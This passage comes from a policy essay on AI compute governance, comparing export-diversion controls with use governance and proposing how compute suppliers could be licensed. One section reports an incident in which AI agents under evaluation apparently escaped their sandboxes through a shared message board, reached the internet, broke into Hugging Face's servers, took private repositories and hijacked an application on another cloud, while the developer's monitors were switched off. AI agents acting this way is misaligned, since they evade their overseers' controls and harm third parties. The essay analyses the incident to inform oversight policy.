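Uranium is a better guide here than drugs. Like a chip, a centrifuge lasts for years and can serve peaceful or military purposes, so nuclear regulators need to know what a plant is doing as well as who owns it. They also use breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A regulator could calculate something similar for a data centre from the number and type of its chips. But while physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model requires, and that number falls as algorithms improve.

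Chips are also harder to police than uranium because they aren't radioactive, so a detector at a port can't pick them out and inspectors can't use radiation to check what a facility has been handling. Enriched uranium also has a narrower range of uses than a highly capable model. The biggest difference may be that people can copy a model. Someone who downloads a dangerous model's weights can skip the expensive training, whereas knowing how to design a nuclear weapon doesn't supply the material to build one.

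Nuclear controls have an encouraging record. Sastry and colleagues partly credit them for the absence of nuclear terrorism in almost 80 years, although North Korea still built weapons with the help of smuggling networks. Compute also has fewer suppliers at some stages. Some steps in making AI chips depend on one company, while each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But states built the nuclear system over decades, mostly in response to crises, and AI may develop too quickly for governments to take that long.

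### Six cases

In the table, the control that acts first is the one with the earliest realistic chance of preventing the harm.

| Case | Control that acts first | What someone would have to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Diversion control | Who the real buyer is, and whether the chips are still where they should be | Front companies, dummy servers, sites that nobody inspects |
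| Rental through a third country | Diversion control, applied to access | The customer's ultimate parent, its clients and how much compute it can use | Hidden owners or clients, orders kept below the threshold |
| Lawful customer training a dangerous model | Use governance | How large the training run is and what the model can do | The supplier can measure the size but not the abilities |
| Developer using its own chips | Use governance by a regulator | The same facts, from someone independent of the developer | The developer reports on itself |
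| Work split among small renters | Diversion control if a barred company is responsible, otherwise use governance | That one party controls all the accounts | Suppliers don't combine their records |
| OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face | Use governance inside the developer | What the agents are doing while they do it | Nobody monitors the agents, or nobody stops them |

Control of use can do almost nothing about smuggled chips. Once the chips are in Shanghai, their operator has no reason to count a customer's computing operations for American officials or to shut down a training run at their request. Diversion control has to stop the chips before they arrive, and the large estimates of smuggling suggest that it often fails.

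When a restricted company rents chips in a third country, the operator needs to know who the customer is and sometimes what the customer is doing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the remote-access rule "looks through the direct customer". Even a perfect check of who owns a customer would not reveal the customer's clients.

It can be difficult even to tell which companies are restricted. Suppose a Chinese investor controls a company that has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company. BIS expects the data centre to find out about the investor, but according to BIS's summary of its rule, the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement more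 broadly, as covering companies owned or controlled by Chinese individuals or entities. On that reading, the data centre might need a licence to serve this customer.

An American company that trains a hacking model in Virginia passes every diversion check. Its supplier could notice a large training run and tell a regulator, who could then ask for safety test results. This would fail if the model was dangerous but small, or if the tests missed what it could do. The supplier's records would still be useful, because without them the regulator might not know the model existed.

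If a developer owns its chips, no cloud company can alert the regulator, but the chip supplier could still report the sale. A regulator who knew that a developer had bought 50,000 H100s could calculate that it was able to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under two months. The regulator would then know which developers to inspect, though not what they had trained.

A developer could split its work among small accounts to avoid both kinds of control. Suppose it sets up 20 companies that each rent 500 H100s from a different supplier. Together they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than ten months, but each would perform only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below even the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Each account would also have about 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million at which the remote-access rule applies, although the 20 accounts together would have 13 times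 that amount.

The 20 accounts are a case of diversion if a company in Beijing is behind them, and a problem of use if an American developer is. Either way, the suppliers would have to discover that the accounts belong together. They would have a better chance if the developer was training one model than if it was running separate copies of a finished one. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, to protect privacy and spare ordinary users, so under their approach some of this risk would remain by design.

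### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were looking for solutions to the test, and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

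Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Instead, agents left one another messages in a shared software service and used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI says the board let them pool computing power across tests that were meant to be separate. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

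Diversion control could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was entitled to all the compute it was using. A limit on the size of training runs would not have prevented it either, because the agents were being tested rather than trained. OpenAI rents almost all its compute, but a cloud company that monitored only chip-hours and power use would have seen one of its largest customers running models as usual. The company might have seen traffic going to the internet, but it would have needed OpenAI to tell it which machines were supposed to be isolated.

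OpenAI was in the best position to act, and it had several warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some of the weaknesses.
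- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- From 11 to 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity, and the next day it connected that activity to the attack.

The delay at the end is striking because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

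OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. They might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. The company calculated afterwards that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier version might have done worse.

Much of the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days in total at the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the events of May and June. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*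 (2026) concluded from OpenAI's own account that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

The incident therefore supports controlling use, but mostly through rules inside the developer. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A compute supplier could ask whether a customer had such a rule, but to apply the rule, the supplier would have to see what the customer's models were doing.

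The agents also used compute at a second supplier, the cloud platform Modal, by taking over an application that somebody else was running there. They kept it as a base for later attacks. An identity check on Modal's customer would not have prevented this, because a genuine customer's application can also be taken over.

### One control or both?

The best argument for diversion control alone is that governments have other ways of dealing with lawful customers. If an American company's model damages a hospital, the hospital can sue and prosecutors can bring charges, but neither can do much to a company in Shanghai. Diversion control also depends on facts an inspector can check, such as an owner's name or a serial number, and doesn't require officials to judge which models are dangerous. Sastry and colleagues call compute controls a blunt tool and observe that policymakers often prefer to penalise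 harm after it happens.

They make an exception for harm so large that no company could pay for it, which would include catastrophic harm from frontier models. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak protection against harm that a company doesn't notice it is causing. OpenAI already had strong reasons not to hack Hugging Face, and it still left its monitors off.

Someone who worries mainly about dangerous models could argue for controlling only how compute is used. The risk depends on what a chip is used for, and a smuggled chip might only be used to forecast the weather. Most compute is lawfully held and could still be used to train dangerous models. Epoch AI's estimates of the five leading developers' compute add up to about nine times its median estimate of the compute diverted to China. Export controls also encourage China to develop its own chips, over which American suppliers would have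 no influence.

Rules on how chips are used work only where the chips' operator has to obey them. If developers could freely move chips to countries without such rules, even the strictest licence would apply only to those who chose to stay. Diversion control keeps chips where a regulator can enforce rules on their use, and use governance supplies those rules. The case for having both is therefore stronger than the case for either alone, at least for large training runs. The two controls could also share records, since both require knowing who the customer is, who owns it and how many chips it uses.

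Even if diversion control and control of use shared records, a licence covering both would need a separate threshold for each. The remote-access rule sets a low threshold to catch restricted companies that only want to run models. If the same threshold triggered questions about use, many harmless domestic customers would have to answer them. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would spare those customers, but a restricted company could rent hundreds of H100s for years without reaching it.

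## What would a licence for compute suppliers contain?

Most proposals to license compute suppliers are small parts of larger plans for licensing AI developers. They generally agree that a supplier should guard its data centres and know its customers. They differ widely on how big a supplier must be to need a licence, and few explain how it would get or lose one.

### Who has proposed licensing suppliers

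Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests separate licences for data centres, model development and deployment. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which customers train frontier models. OpenAI would need a development licence to train a model in one of them, and a deployment licence before customers could use it. Smith wants rules for the data centre because a regulator who checked a model only before its release might be too late to stop a foreign government from stealing it from a badly guarded building.

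He also considers requiring only a deployment licence, which a developer could get by showing that it had trained the model securely. Suppliers would then need no licence, because developers would have good reason to avoid insecure suppliers.

Heim and colleagues want suppliers to screen developers on the government's behalf, so somebody has to check the suppliers. They tentatively suggest that governments could license suppliers as they license operators of critical infrastructure. Their examples of licensing authorities include Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, and the California Energy Commission.

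The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete draft bill, *Model Legislation* (2024), which the blogger thezvi (2024) reviewed section by section in *RTFB*. For the riskier AI systems, the bill would have required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of a model's weights, and deployment. Each hardware permit would have covered a specific collection of chips, and the holder would have had to apply again before substantially changing it. When the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a new version, it described permits for deployment, but for data centres it listed minimum standards of physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks.

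ControlAI, a campaign group, has a simpler plan that would require cloud companies and data centres capable of more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second to get a compute licence, track their hardware and run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Models and the applications built on them would need separate licences.

Other proposals stop short of licensing the supplier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only developers that accept government oversight be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Regulators might eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance. Suppliers would have to report on usage and admit auditors, but the developer, not the supplier, would need permission.

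In 2024, four senators proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). A bill followed that December, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reprints it in full as *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have required owners of data centres capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second to report each site's location and owner. It would also have required chip sellers and cloud companies to follow know-your-customer (KYC) standards for foreign customers and report on how they applied them. Because the bill treated any company organised under American law as a US person, the Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese developer would have escaped the checks. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

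Proposals in Congress in 2026 would license auditors rather than compute suppliers. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official license independent organisations to assess the safety measures of very large developers, according to a summary by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and a supplier's licence would go well beyond such rules.

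Belfield relies mainly on nuclear regulation and mentions the pharmaceutical industry only in passing, while Heim and colleagues compare suppliers with utilities. None of them bases the case on drug registration. The comparison with utilities works well for security and continuity of service, but not for checking what customers do with the service, which a water company doesn't have to do.

### Which firms would need a licence

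Heim and colleagues would regulate the company that owns and operates the data centres rather than each building. They would cover companies whose customers can run whatever software they like, but not those that only sell access to a finished model. A start-up that rents 500 chips to run a translation service would therefore count as a customer rather than a supplier.

For chip designers and server makers, a licence would mostly duplicate export controls and the existing list of approved designers. Those rules largely don't cover sales within the United States. The government could track these sales through a registry without having to decide whether a company such as Nvidia should be allowed to operate.

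Resale is more awkward because the company that owns the chips doesn't deal with the final customer. When Microsoft rents capacity from a smaller cloud company and rents it out again, the law could let the smaller company rely on Microsoft's licence, much as a drug manufacturer relies on its buyer's registration. Otherwise both companies would have to investigate the same customer, and the smaller one would have to do so through Microsoft.

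Proposals for the size threshold vary enormously. The lowest comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025):

| Scheme | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Governments monitor the chips |
| ControlAI | 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second | 100 | The supplier needs a licence |
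| 2024 Senate bill | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second at one site | 101,000 | The owner reports the site |

A threshold of 16 chips, which fill two ordinary servers, might make sense for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, since someone could cheat by combining many small clusters. It would make little sense for an ordinary business licence, because even 100 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about 80 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

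The Senate bill's threshold was too high to cover every important supplier. A company with 20,000 H100s in one building could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than five months and would not have had to report. The bill also counted each site separately, so a company with ten sites of 90,000 H100s each could have avoided reporting.

A threshold of 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, counted across the whole company, would avoid both problems. That is the capacity of about 10,000 H100s, which could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under ten months. Smaller suppliers could still matter if a customer used several of them, but they could be registered rather than licensed.

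Thresholds based on the compute used to train a model can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count a failed training run that the developer restarts, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead decide which companies to cover using a measure such as yearly spending on AI research or compute.

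Their argument is about developers, but it also favours basing the licensing threshold on a supplier's total capacity. An inspector can count a company's chips without knowing how anyone trained a model. The government would still have to raise the threshold as chips improved, or the licence would gradually extend to ordinary cloud companies.

Developers that use their own chips should need a licence at the same threshold as companies that rent chips out, because owned chips are as powerful as rented ones. But identity checks serve no purpose when the supplier is its own customer, so these developers' licences should instead require them to report large training runs and admit outside auditors.

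Heim and colleagues worry that a supplier and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. For the longer term, they suggest rules to keep suppliers sufficiently independent of their customers. A company that broke those rules could lose its operating licence or its access to new chips.

### How an agency would decide

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, officials would have scored a hardware application on its plans for customer checks, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft. They would also have considered the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. A panel of three randomly chosen judges, with help from technical experts, would have had 60 days to decide. The applicant could then have gone to an appeal board and to the courts.

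thezvi likes the three hardware criteria but fears that an administration could use "reputation" to refuse companies it disliked or to keep out newcomers. He also sees the opposite danger. If every company that satisfied the written rules got a permit, the rules would have to be strict enough to stop a company determined to get around them.

This dilemma is less severe for suppliers than for developers. An engineer can check whether a supplier's doors lock and whether its staff share passwords, and an auditor can ask a cloud company to name the owners of its 20 largest customers, but nobody can yet write a reliable checklist for a safe model. The law could therefore oblige the agency to license every supplier that met published standards, with some discretion to refuse in cases such as an applicant whose main shareholder is a convicted smuggler. Because the applicant has most of the evidence,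 it should have to prove that it meets the standards, as a bulk drug manufacturer must.

thezvi also objects that giving companies several chances to appeal makes it more likely that a dangerous model gets through. For suppliers this matters less. The agency can take a licence away from a supplier that it approved by mistake, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied.

### Conditions of the licence

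A licensed supplier would have obligations similar to those airlines already have. Heim and colleagues note that airlines must maintain security plans, keep records of passengers, verify identities and refuse boarding in certain cases.

Security is probably the best reason to require a licence, because fining a supplier after a theft doesn't recover the stolen model. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection, from SL1 to SL5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company yet met SL3, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A law that required SL3 immediately would have closed every frontier data centre. A more realistic law would have started with what good suppliers already did and set dates for reaching the higher levels.

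The KYC condition could adopt the scheme proposed by Egan and Heim, with suppliers reporting their largest users to the agency.

Belfield would also give auditors anonymised reports on how busy the chips are. One method he cites sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that should be idle doesn't answer in time, it may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is busy, but not what it is working on. The method would be less useful at a cloud company whose chips are nearly always busy with lawful jobs.

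Customers will want firm limits on what the agency can collect. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) would let monitoring software on chips record whether a training run passed a threshold, or take snapshots of the model's weights, but not collect the training data. Snapshots would put the model at risk of theft, so a supplier's licence should leave them out.

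The law could let the agency add conditions that rely on proof from the chips themselves once the technology is ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, even on-chip metering is not yet reliable enough for regulation.

The duty to cut off a customer would be the hardest condition to write. Heim and colleagues call for a channel between suppliers and the regulator, a way for customers to appeal, and formal rules on when a developer may use compute on a given scale. Without clear rules, suppliers might turn away harmless customers, much as drug wholesalers capped pharmacies' orders to avoid lawsuits.

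### Duration and penalties

A cloud company may install new chips every month, so if each substantial addition required a new permit, as in the 2024 model bill, the company might always have an application pending. thezvi accepts this design only if the process is quick and cheap when nothing is wrong. A three-year licence for the company would be easier to administer. The company would have to file a yearly return and tell the agency about new sites, new owners and large increases in capacity.

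The model bill would also have let the President suspend permits and limit access to hardware in an AI emergency for up to a year. Continuing beyond that would have required Congress's approval. Closing a whole cloud company would cut off its innocent customers, which might include hospitals. In most cases the agency would only need to close one account, stop frontier training at one site, or bar the supplier from taking on new large customers.

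Fines need to reflect the size of the supplier. The 2024 Senate bill allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. The maximum would take all the revenue of a company that rents out 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, which comes to $960,000 a day, but a hyperscaler could treat it as a minor expense.

Operating without a licence should also carry a heavier penalty than breaking the licence's conditions. According to thezvi, the model bill made it a misdemeanour to use or improve a frontier model without a permit, but a felony to train one after being refused a permit, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. This might have discouraged developers with weak cases from applying.

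### Who would run it, and must Congress act?

Heim and colleagues propose a new authority inside the Commerce Department, close to BIS and to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Smith also considers the Energy Department, which has expertise in powerful computers at its national laboratories and has long guarded nuclear secrets.

The 2024 model bill proposed a new agency whose senior officials could not own shares in AI companies or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. These restrictions would have reduced conflicts of interest but also excluded many of the people who understood the work.

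The Commerce Department is the most practical choice, because a supplier's licence and an export licence depend on much the same information, including who owns the customer and where the chips are. The department also promotes American industry. Heim and colleagues count this as an advantage, but an official responsible for increasing exports may hesitate to suspend a large exporter. The law could give the final decision to someone without that responsibility.

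The agency would need more money and skilled staff wherever it was housed. The 2024 Senate bill authorised $50 million for its new office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules. According to the Office of Representative Trahan, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Commerce centre that would license auditors, and would let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Neither sum was meant to pay for inspecting every large supplier before it opened.

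Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before any federal agency could license domestic suppliers. Heim and colleagues reviewed two existing statutes in 2024 and thought new legislation would probably be needed. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President control dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, so it could support checks on a Chinese customer but not an American one. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base, but it does not provide for continuous monitoring or a clear way to check that the information is correct.

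A President could therefore probably bring back the cluster reports that Executive Order 14110 required, but could not use these powers to make a supplier wait for permission. Even the legal basis for the reports was uncertain. In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy supported BIS's planned reporting rules but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly.

States could try to license data centres, as California tried to regulate cluster operators through SB 1047. But CSIS reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

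A federal licence might also face a constitutional challenge. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would stop speech before it happens. thezvi, who quotes him, thinks this was a false alarm. A licence to rent out hardware is further removed from speech than a permit to release a model, so it should be easier to defend. It would be harder to defend if officials could refuse a supplier because of what its customers' models might generate.

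### A cloud company with 20,000 chips

Suppose Congress requires a licence for suppliers whose chips can perform more than 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. Licensed suppliers would have to check any customer that rents more than 1,000 H100s and report any that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. Ridgeline, an invented company, is building data centres for 12,000 H100s in Ohio and 8,000 in Texas. Their combined peak speed is about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so Ridgeline would need a licence.

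Ridgeline sends the agency the names of its owners, a list of its chips' serial numbers, an outside security audit and its procedures for checking customers. An inspector picks 100 of its 2,500 servers from the list and finds all of them. In Texas she also discovers that several contractors share an administrator's password. The agency licenses the Ohio site after 55 days and the Texas site after 85, once Ridgeline has fixed the password problem.

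If all the chips had been ready on the day Ridgeline applied, the wait would have cost it about $64 million in rent at $2 an hour. Applying while the data centres were still under construction would have been much cheaper. The law should allow this, with a final inspection when the chips arrive.

A medical research company then rents 8,000 chips for six months. Ridgeline checks who owns the company and what it plans to do. With the chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, the customer passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the 37th day, and Ridgeline reports it. The agency can now ask the customer about safety tests, which Ridgeline isn't qualified to judge. When Ridgeline later adds 4,000 chips in Ohio, it only has to notify the agency.

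In the second year, an advertising company that has been renting 900 chips, too few to require a check, increases its order to 3,000. Ridgeline's sales staff approve the order without checking the customer, which breaches the licence. An auditor notices seven months later, by which time the customer could have performed about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so Ridgeline has also missed a report.

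The agency gives Ridgeline 14 days to complete the check, fines it, and bars it from accepting new large customers until the auditor has approved its procedures. The advertising company turns out to be harmless, but Ridgeline is still at fault because it would have served a smuggler's front company in the same way.

Ridgeline applies to renew its licence 90 days before it expires. If the agency decides late, the old licence continues until the decision. Because of the breach, the agency renews the licence for one year instead of three.

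### When registration would be enough

Most of Ridgeline's story would be the same if the law only required it to register. Congress could still make registered suppliers list their chips, check and report large customers, admit inspectors and pay fines. The 2024 Senate bill imposed some of these duties without requiring suppliers to hold a licence. Ridgeline could have filed a form and opened the same day, and the agency could have focused on suspicious companies instead of inspecting every applicant.

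The licence let the agency keep the Texas site closed until Ridgeline had fixed its passwords. Under registration, an inspector might have found the problem only after a customer had stored a frontier model there. The licence also let the agency restrict new business and shorten the renewal. Congress could give the agency the same powers over registered companies, but registration would then amount to licensing.

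Registration is therefore the cheaper way to find out where large clusters are, who owns them and who rents them. Prior approval is easier to justify for sites that hold the weights of frontier models, because nobody can undo a theft. Congress could combine the two by registering all large suppliers and licensing only the sites that hold frontier weights. Ridgeline could then open in Texas straight away, but it would have to fix its passwords before a customer could train a frontier model there.

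## Should competitors or the public be able to object to a compute licence?

In the Ridgeline example, only the company and the agency took part in the licensing decision. Congress could keep that arrangement, or it could give outsiders anything from a published notice to the power to delay a licence for a year.

### Four rights and who might hold them

The weakest right that competitors or the public could have is to see a notice that somebody has applied for a licence. If the notice named the applicant's owners, a journalist could check whether any of them had a record of smuggling. A right to comment lets people send in evidence that the agency must consider. A right to take part in a hearing lets them call witnesses and answer the applicant's evidence, but only if the agency holds a hearing. The strongest right is to force a hearing even if the agency's staff are satisfied with the application.

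Congress would also have to choose who gets each right. A competitor has an obvious motive to object, but it may also know which supplier accepted the customers it turned away. A customer may know how well a supplier protects its models, but may not want to annoy a company it depends on for chips. Neighbours know about noise and water use, but usually not who is renting the machines. A research group such as C4ADS can trace owners and shipments through public records. Other government agencies may have intelligence reports that nobody else can see.

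Existing licensing systems combine these rights in very different ways:

| Licence | Who can comment or object in writing | Who can force a hearing before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk drug manufacturer | Competitors | No outsider |
| Drug importer | Competitors | Competitors |
| Nuclear reactor | Anyone | Anyone with a direct interest and a specific, supported challenge |
| Broadcast station | Anyone | No outsider automatically, but strong factual evidence can require one |
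| Bank merger | Anyone | No member of the public |
| Export of AI chips | Other government agencies | Nobody, though other agencies can escalate a dispute |

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to grant a hearing, on request, to "any person whose interest may be affected". The NRC says people can also send written comments, attend public meetings, or make a "limited appearance", which means giving a statement at a hearing without becoming a party to the case.

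Anyone who wants to be a party to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing hearing must pass two tests, according to *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear power. First, they must have standing, meaning a direct interest that the decision could affect. For reactors, the NRC presumes standing for anyone living in the surrounding zone where an accident might contaminate food and water. Second, they must submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific challenge to the application or to the NRC staff's analysis. To be admissible, a contention must be relevant to the decision, be supported by facts or an expert, and show a genuine dispute.

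Suppose an engineer who lives ten miles from a planned reactor thinks the applicant has underestimated corrosion in a cooling pipe. She can get a hearing if she identifies the calculation she disputes and supports her own figure. The NRC wouldn't grant a hearing to a neighbour who argues that nuclear power is too dangerous to allow anywhere. It would also reject an argument that one of its regulations is too weak, because objectors generally can't challenge regulations in a hearing about a single plant.

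A board of three judges with legal and technical expertise decides which contentions to admit. It then hears evidence on them, usually questioning the witnesses itself, and rules on them. The losing side can appeal to the NRC's commissioners and then to a federal court.

Objectors get into these hearings fairly often. Over about 20 years, the NRC granted hearing requests in 60 percent of the proceedings in which people filed them, according to its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). Many of the objectors it admitted later lost. When citizens' groups opposed a new licence term for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the board admitted one contention, about corrosion in a safety structure, and rejected several others. It then found that the admitted contention had no merit. The NRC renewed the licence, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

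The NRC held evidentiary hearings on four of the eight applications it granted to build and operate large reactors under a combined licence. These figures don't show how often a hearing stops a plant, because they include only successful applicants. They also don't count cases in which an objection improved an application. For every 15 proceedings with a hearing request, the NRC expects to grant nine requests but hold only five evidentiary hearings. Some of the other disputes may end because the applicant fixes the problem.

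Under the rules that applied until December 2026, the NRC took about three and a half months on average to rule on a contention. Hearing the evidence and reaching a decision was then supposed to take about nine months but usually took much longer. This stage normally began only after the staff had finished reviewing the application, so it could add its full length to the wait.

Objectors don't cause all the delay in contested cases. In 2008, five non-profit groups sought to contest the licence for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the NRC granted it in February 2012. Finan attributes much of the delay to slow approval of the reactor's design, caused in part by new requirements after the Fukushima accident.

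The hearings are expensive even when they don't delay anything. The NRC estimated that each proceeding with a hearing request required about 14,700 hours of work under the old rules. Its own staff and judges accounted for 8,850 of those hours, or about $1.4 million at its labour rate of $158 an hour. It estimated 3,925 hours for the applicant and 1,950 for the objectors, but it had no data on either and called the objectors' figure rough.

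New rules apply to hearings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. Judges must begin taking evidence as soon as practicable after they admit a contention, while the staff are still reviewing the application. After a set date, objectors who want to raise new issues must meet a stricter test. The NRC expects most contested cases to take 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest ones less than six, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. These times are targets, and no case has yet tested them.

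The NRC had also proposed making objectors argue the full merits of a contention before deciding whether to admit it. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* supported faster hearings but argued that objectors should have to prove their case only after admission. The NRC dropped that part of the proposal. This was sensible because an objector often needs the applicant's documents to complete its case and may not get them until it becomes a party.

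The Atomic Energy Act also requires hearings on certain licences even when nobody objects. The Act does not specify their purpose or format, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). An Idaho National Laboratory study, which Finan cites, found that these hearings typically delayed a licence by about six months and achieved little. The NRC has since made them much shorter by relying mainly on documents. A compute law should not require hearings when nobody objects.

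### Broadcast and telecom licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations and many of the wireless services that telephone companies run. Under section 309(d) of the Communications Act, a "party in interest" can file a petition to deny an application. The petition must allege specific facts, and someone with personal knowledge must swear to them. The FCC must hold a hearing if the petition raises a substantial and material question of fact. Otherwise it can reject the petition with a short explanation and grant the licence.

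Competitors have long had a role in US broadcast licensing. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that an existing radio station could challenge a new rival's licence in court because it stood to lose money. But the loss itself was not a reason to refuse the licence, so the station had to show that the FCC had made some other mistake. The court was relying on the station's self-interest to bring a question of public interest before a judge.

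Viewers had to go to court to get the same role. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and local residents opposed the renewal of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, which they accused of discriminating against Black viewers. The FCC refused to treat them as parties and renewed the licence for a year without a hearing. A federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that representatives of the audience could take part. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence again, but the court threw out the renewal in 1969.

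This is the clearest example here of public objectors changing a result, and it took five years. They succeeded because they knew something the FCC had been willing to overlook and could take the FCC to court. They would have failed if they had only had the right to send letters.

Objectors can also use petitions to extract money. An applicant that loses revenue every week it waits for a licence may pay a rival or campaign group to withdraw, even if the petition has no merit. FCC rules therefore require objectors who withdraw to disclose any agreement, and limit what they receive to their legitimate and prudent expenses. A compute law that allowed petitions would need the same rules from the start.

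### Banks

Bank regulators rely mostly on written comments. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, generally gives the public 30 days to comment on a charter application and decides for itself whether to hold a hearing. Figures on bank mergers show how such comments are associated with delay. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Applications and M&A* gives the average time to approve a merger, with the number of mergers in brackets:

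| Year | With adverse public comments | Without adverse public comments |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 263 days (2) | 76 days (94) |
| 2024 | 233 days (5) | 101 days (94) |
| 2025 | 142 days (11) | 80 days (134) |

Mergers that drew adverse comments therefore took 62 days longer in 2025, and 96 days longer over the three years combined. The comments probably did not cause all of this difference, because large or controversial mergers attract more comments and would take longer to review anyway. In 2025 the Federal Reserve took 393 days to approve one merger of two large institutions. It blamed competition questions and coordination among agencies as well as more than 6,000 public comments.

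Some of the delay comes from the Federal Reserve's procedure. Its regional banks can approve routine applications, but those that draw a serious adverse comment usually go to the Board in Washington. A compute agency could avoid this source of delay by letting the same officials decide routine and contested applications.

The Federal Reserve denied three of 5,272 bank applications of all kinds from 2020 to 2025, and applicants withdrew 270, according to its *Banking Applications Activity Semiannual Report* (2024) and later figures. Some applicants may have withdrawn because of public comments, while others may have expected a refusal or changed their plans. The figures show that applications that receive comments tend to take longer, but they don't separate the reasons for withdrawal, so they don't show how often comments change the result.

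### Export licences are confidential

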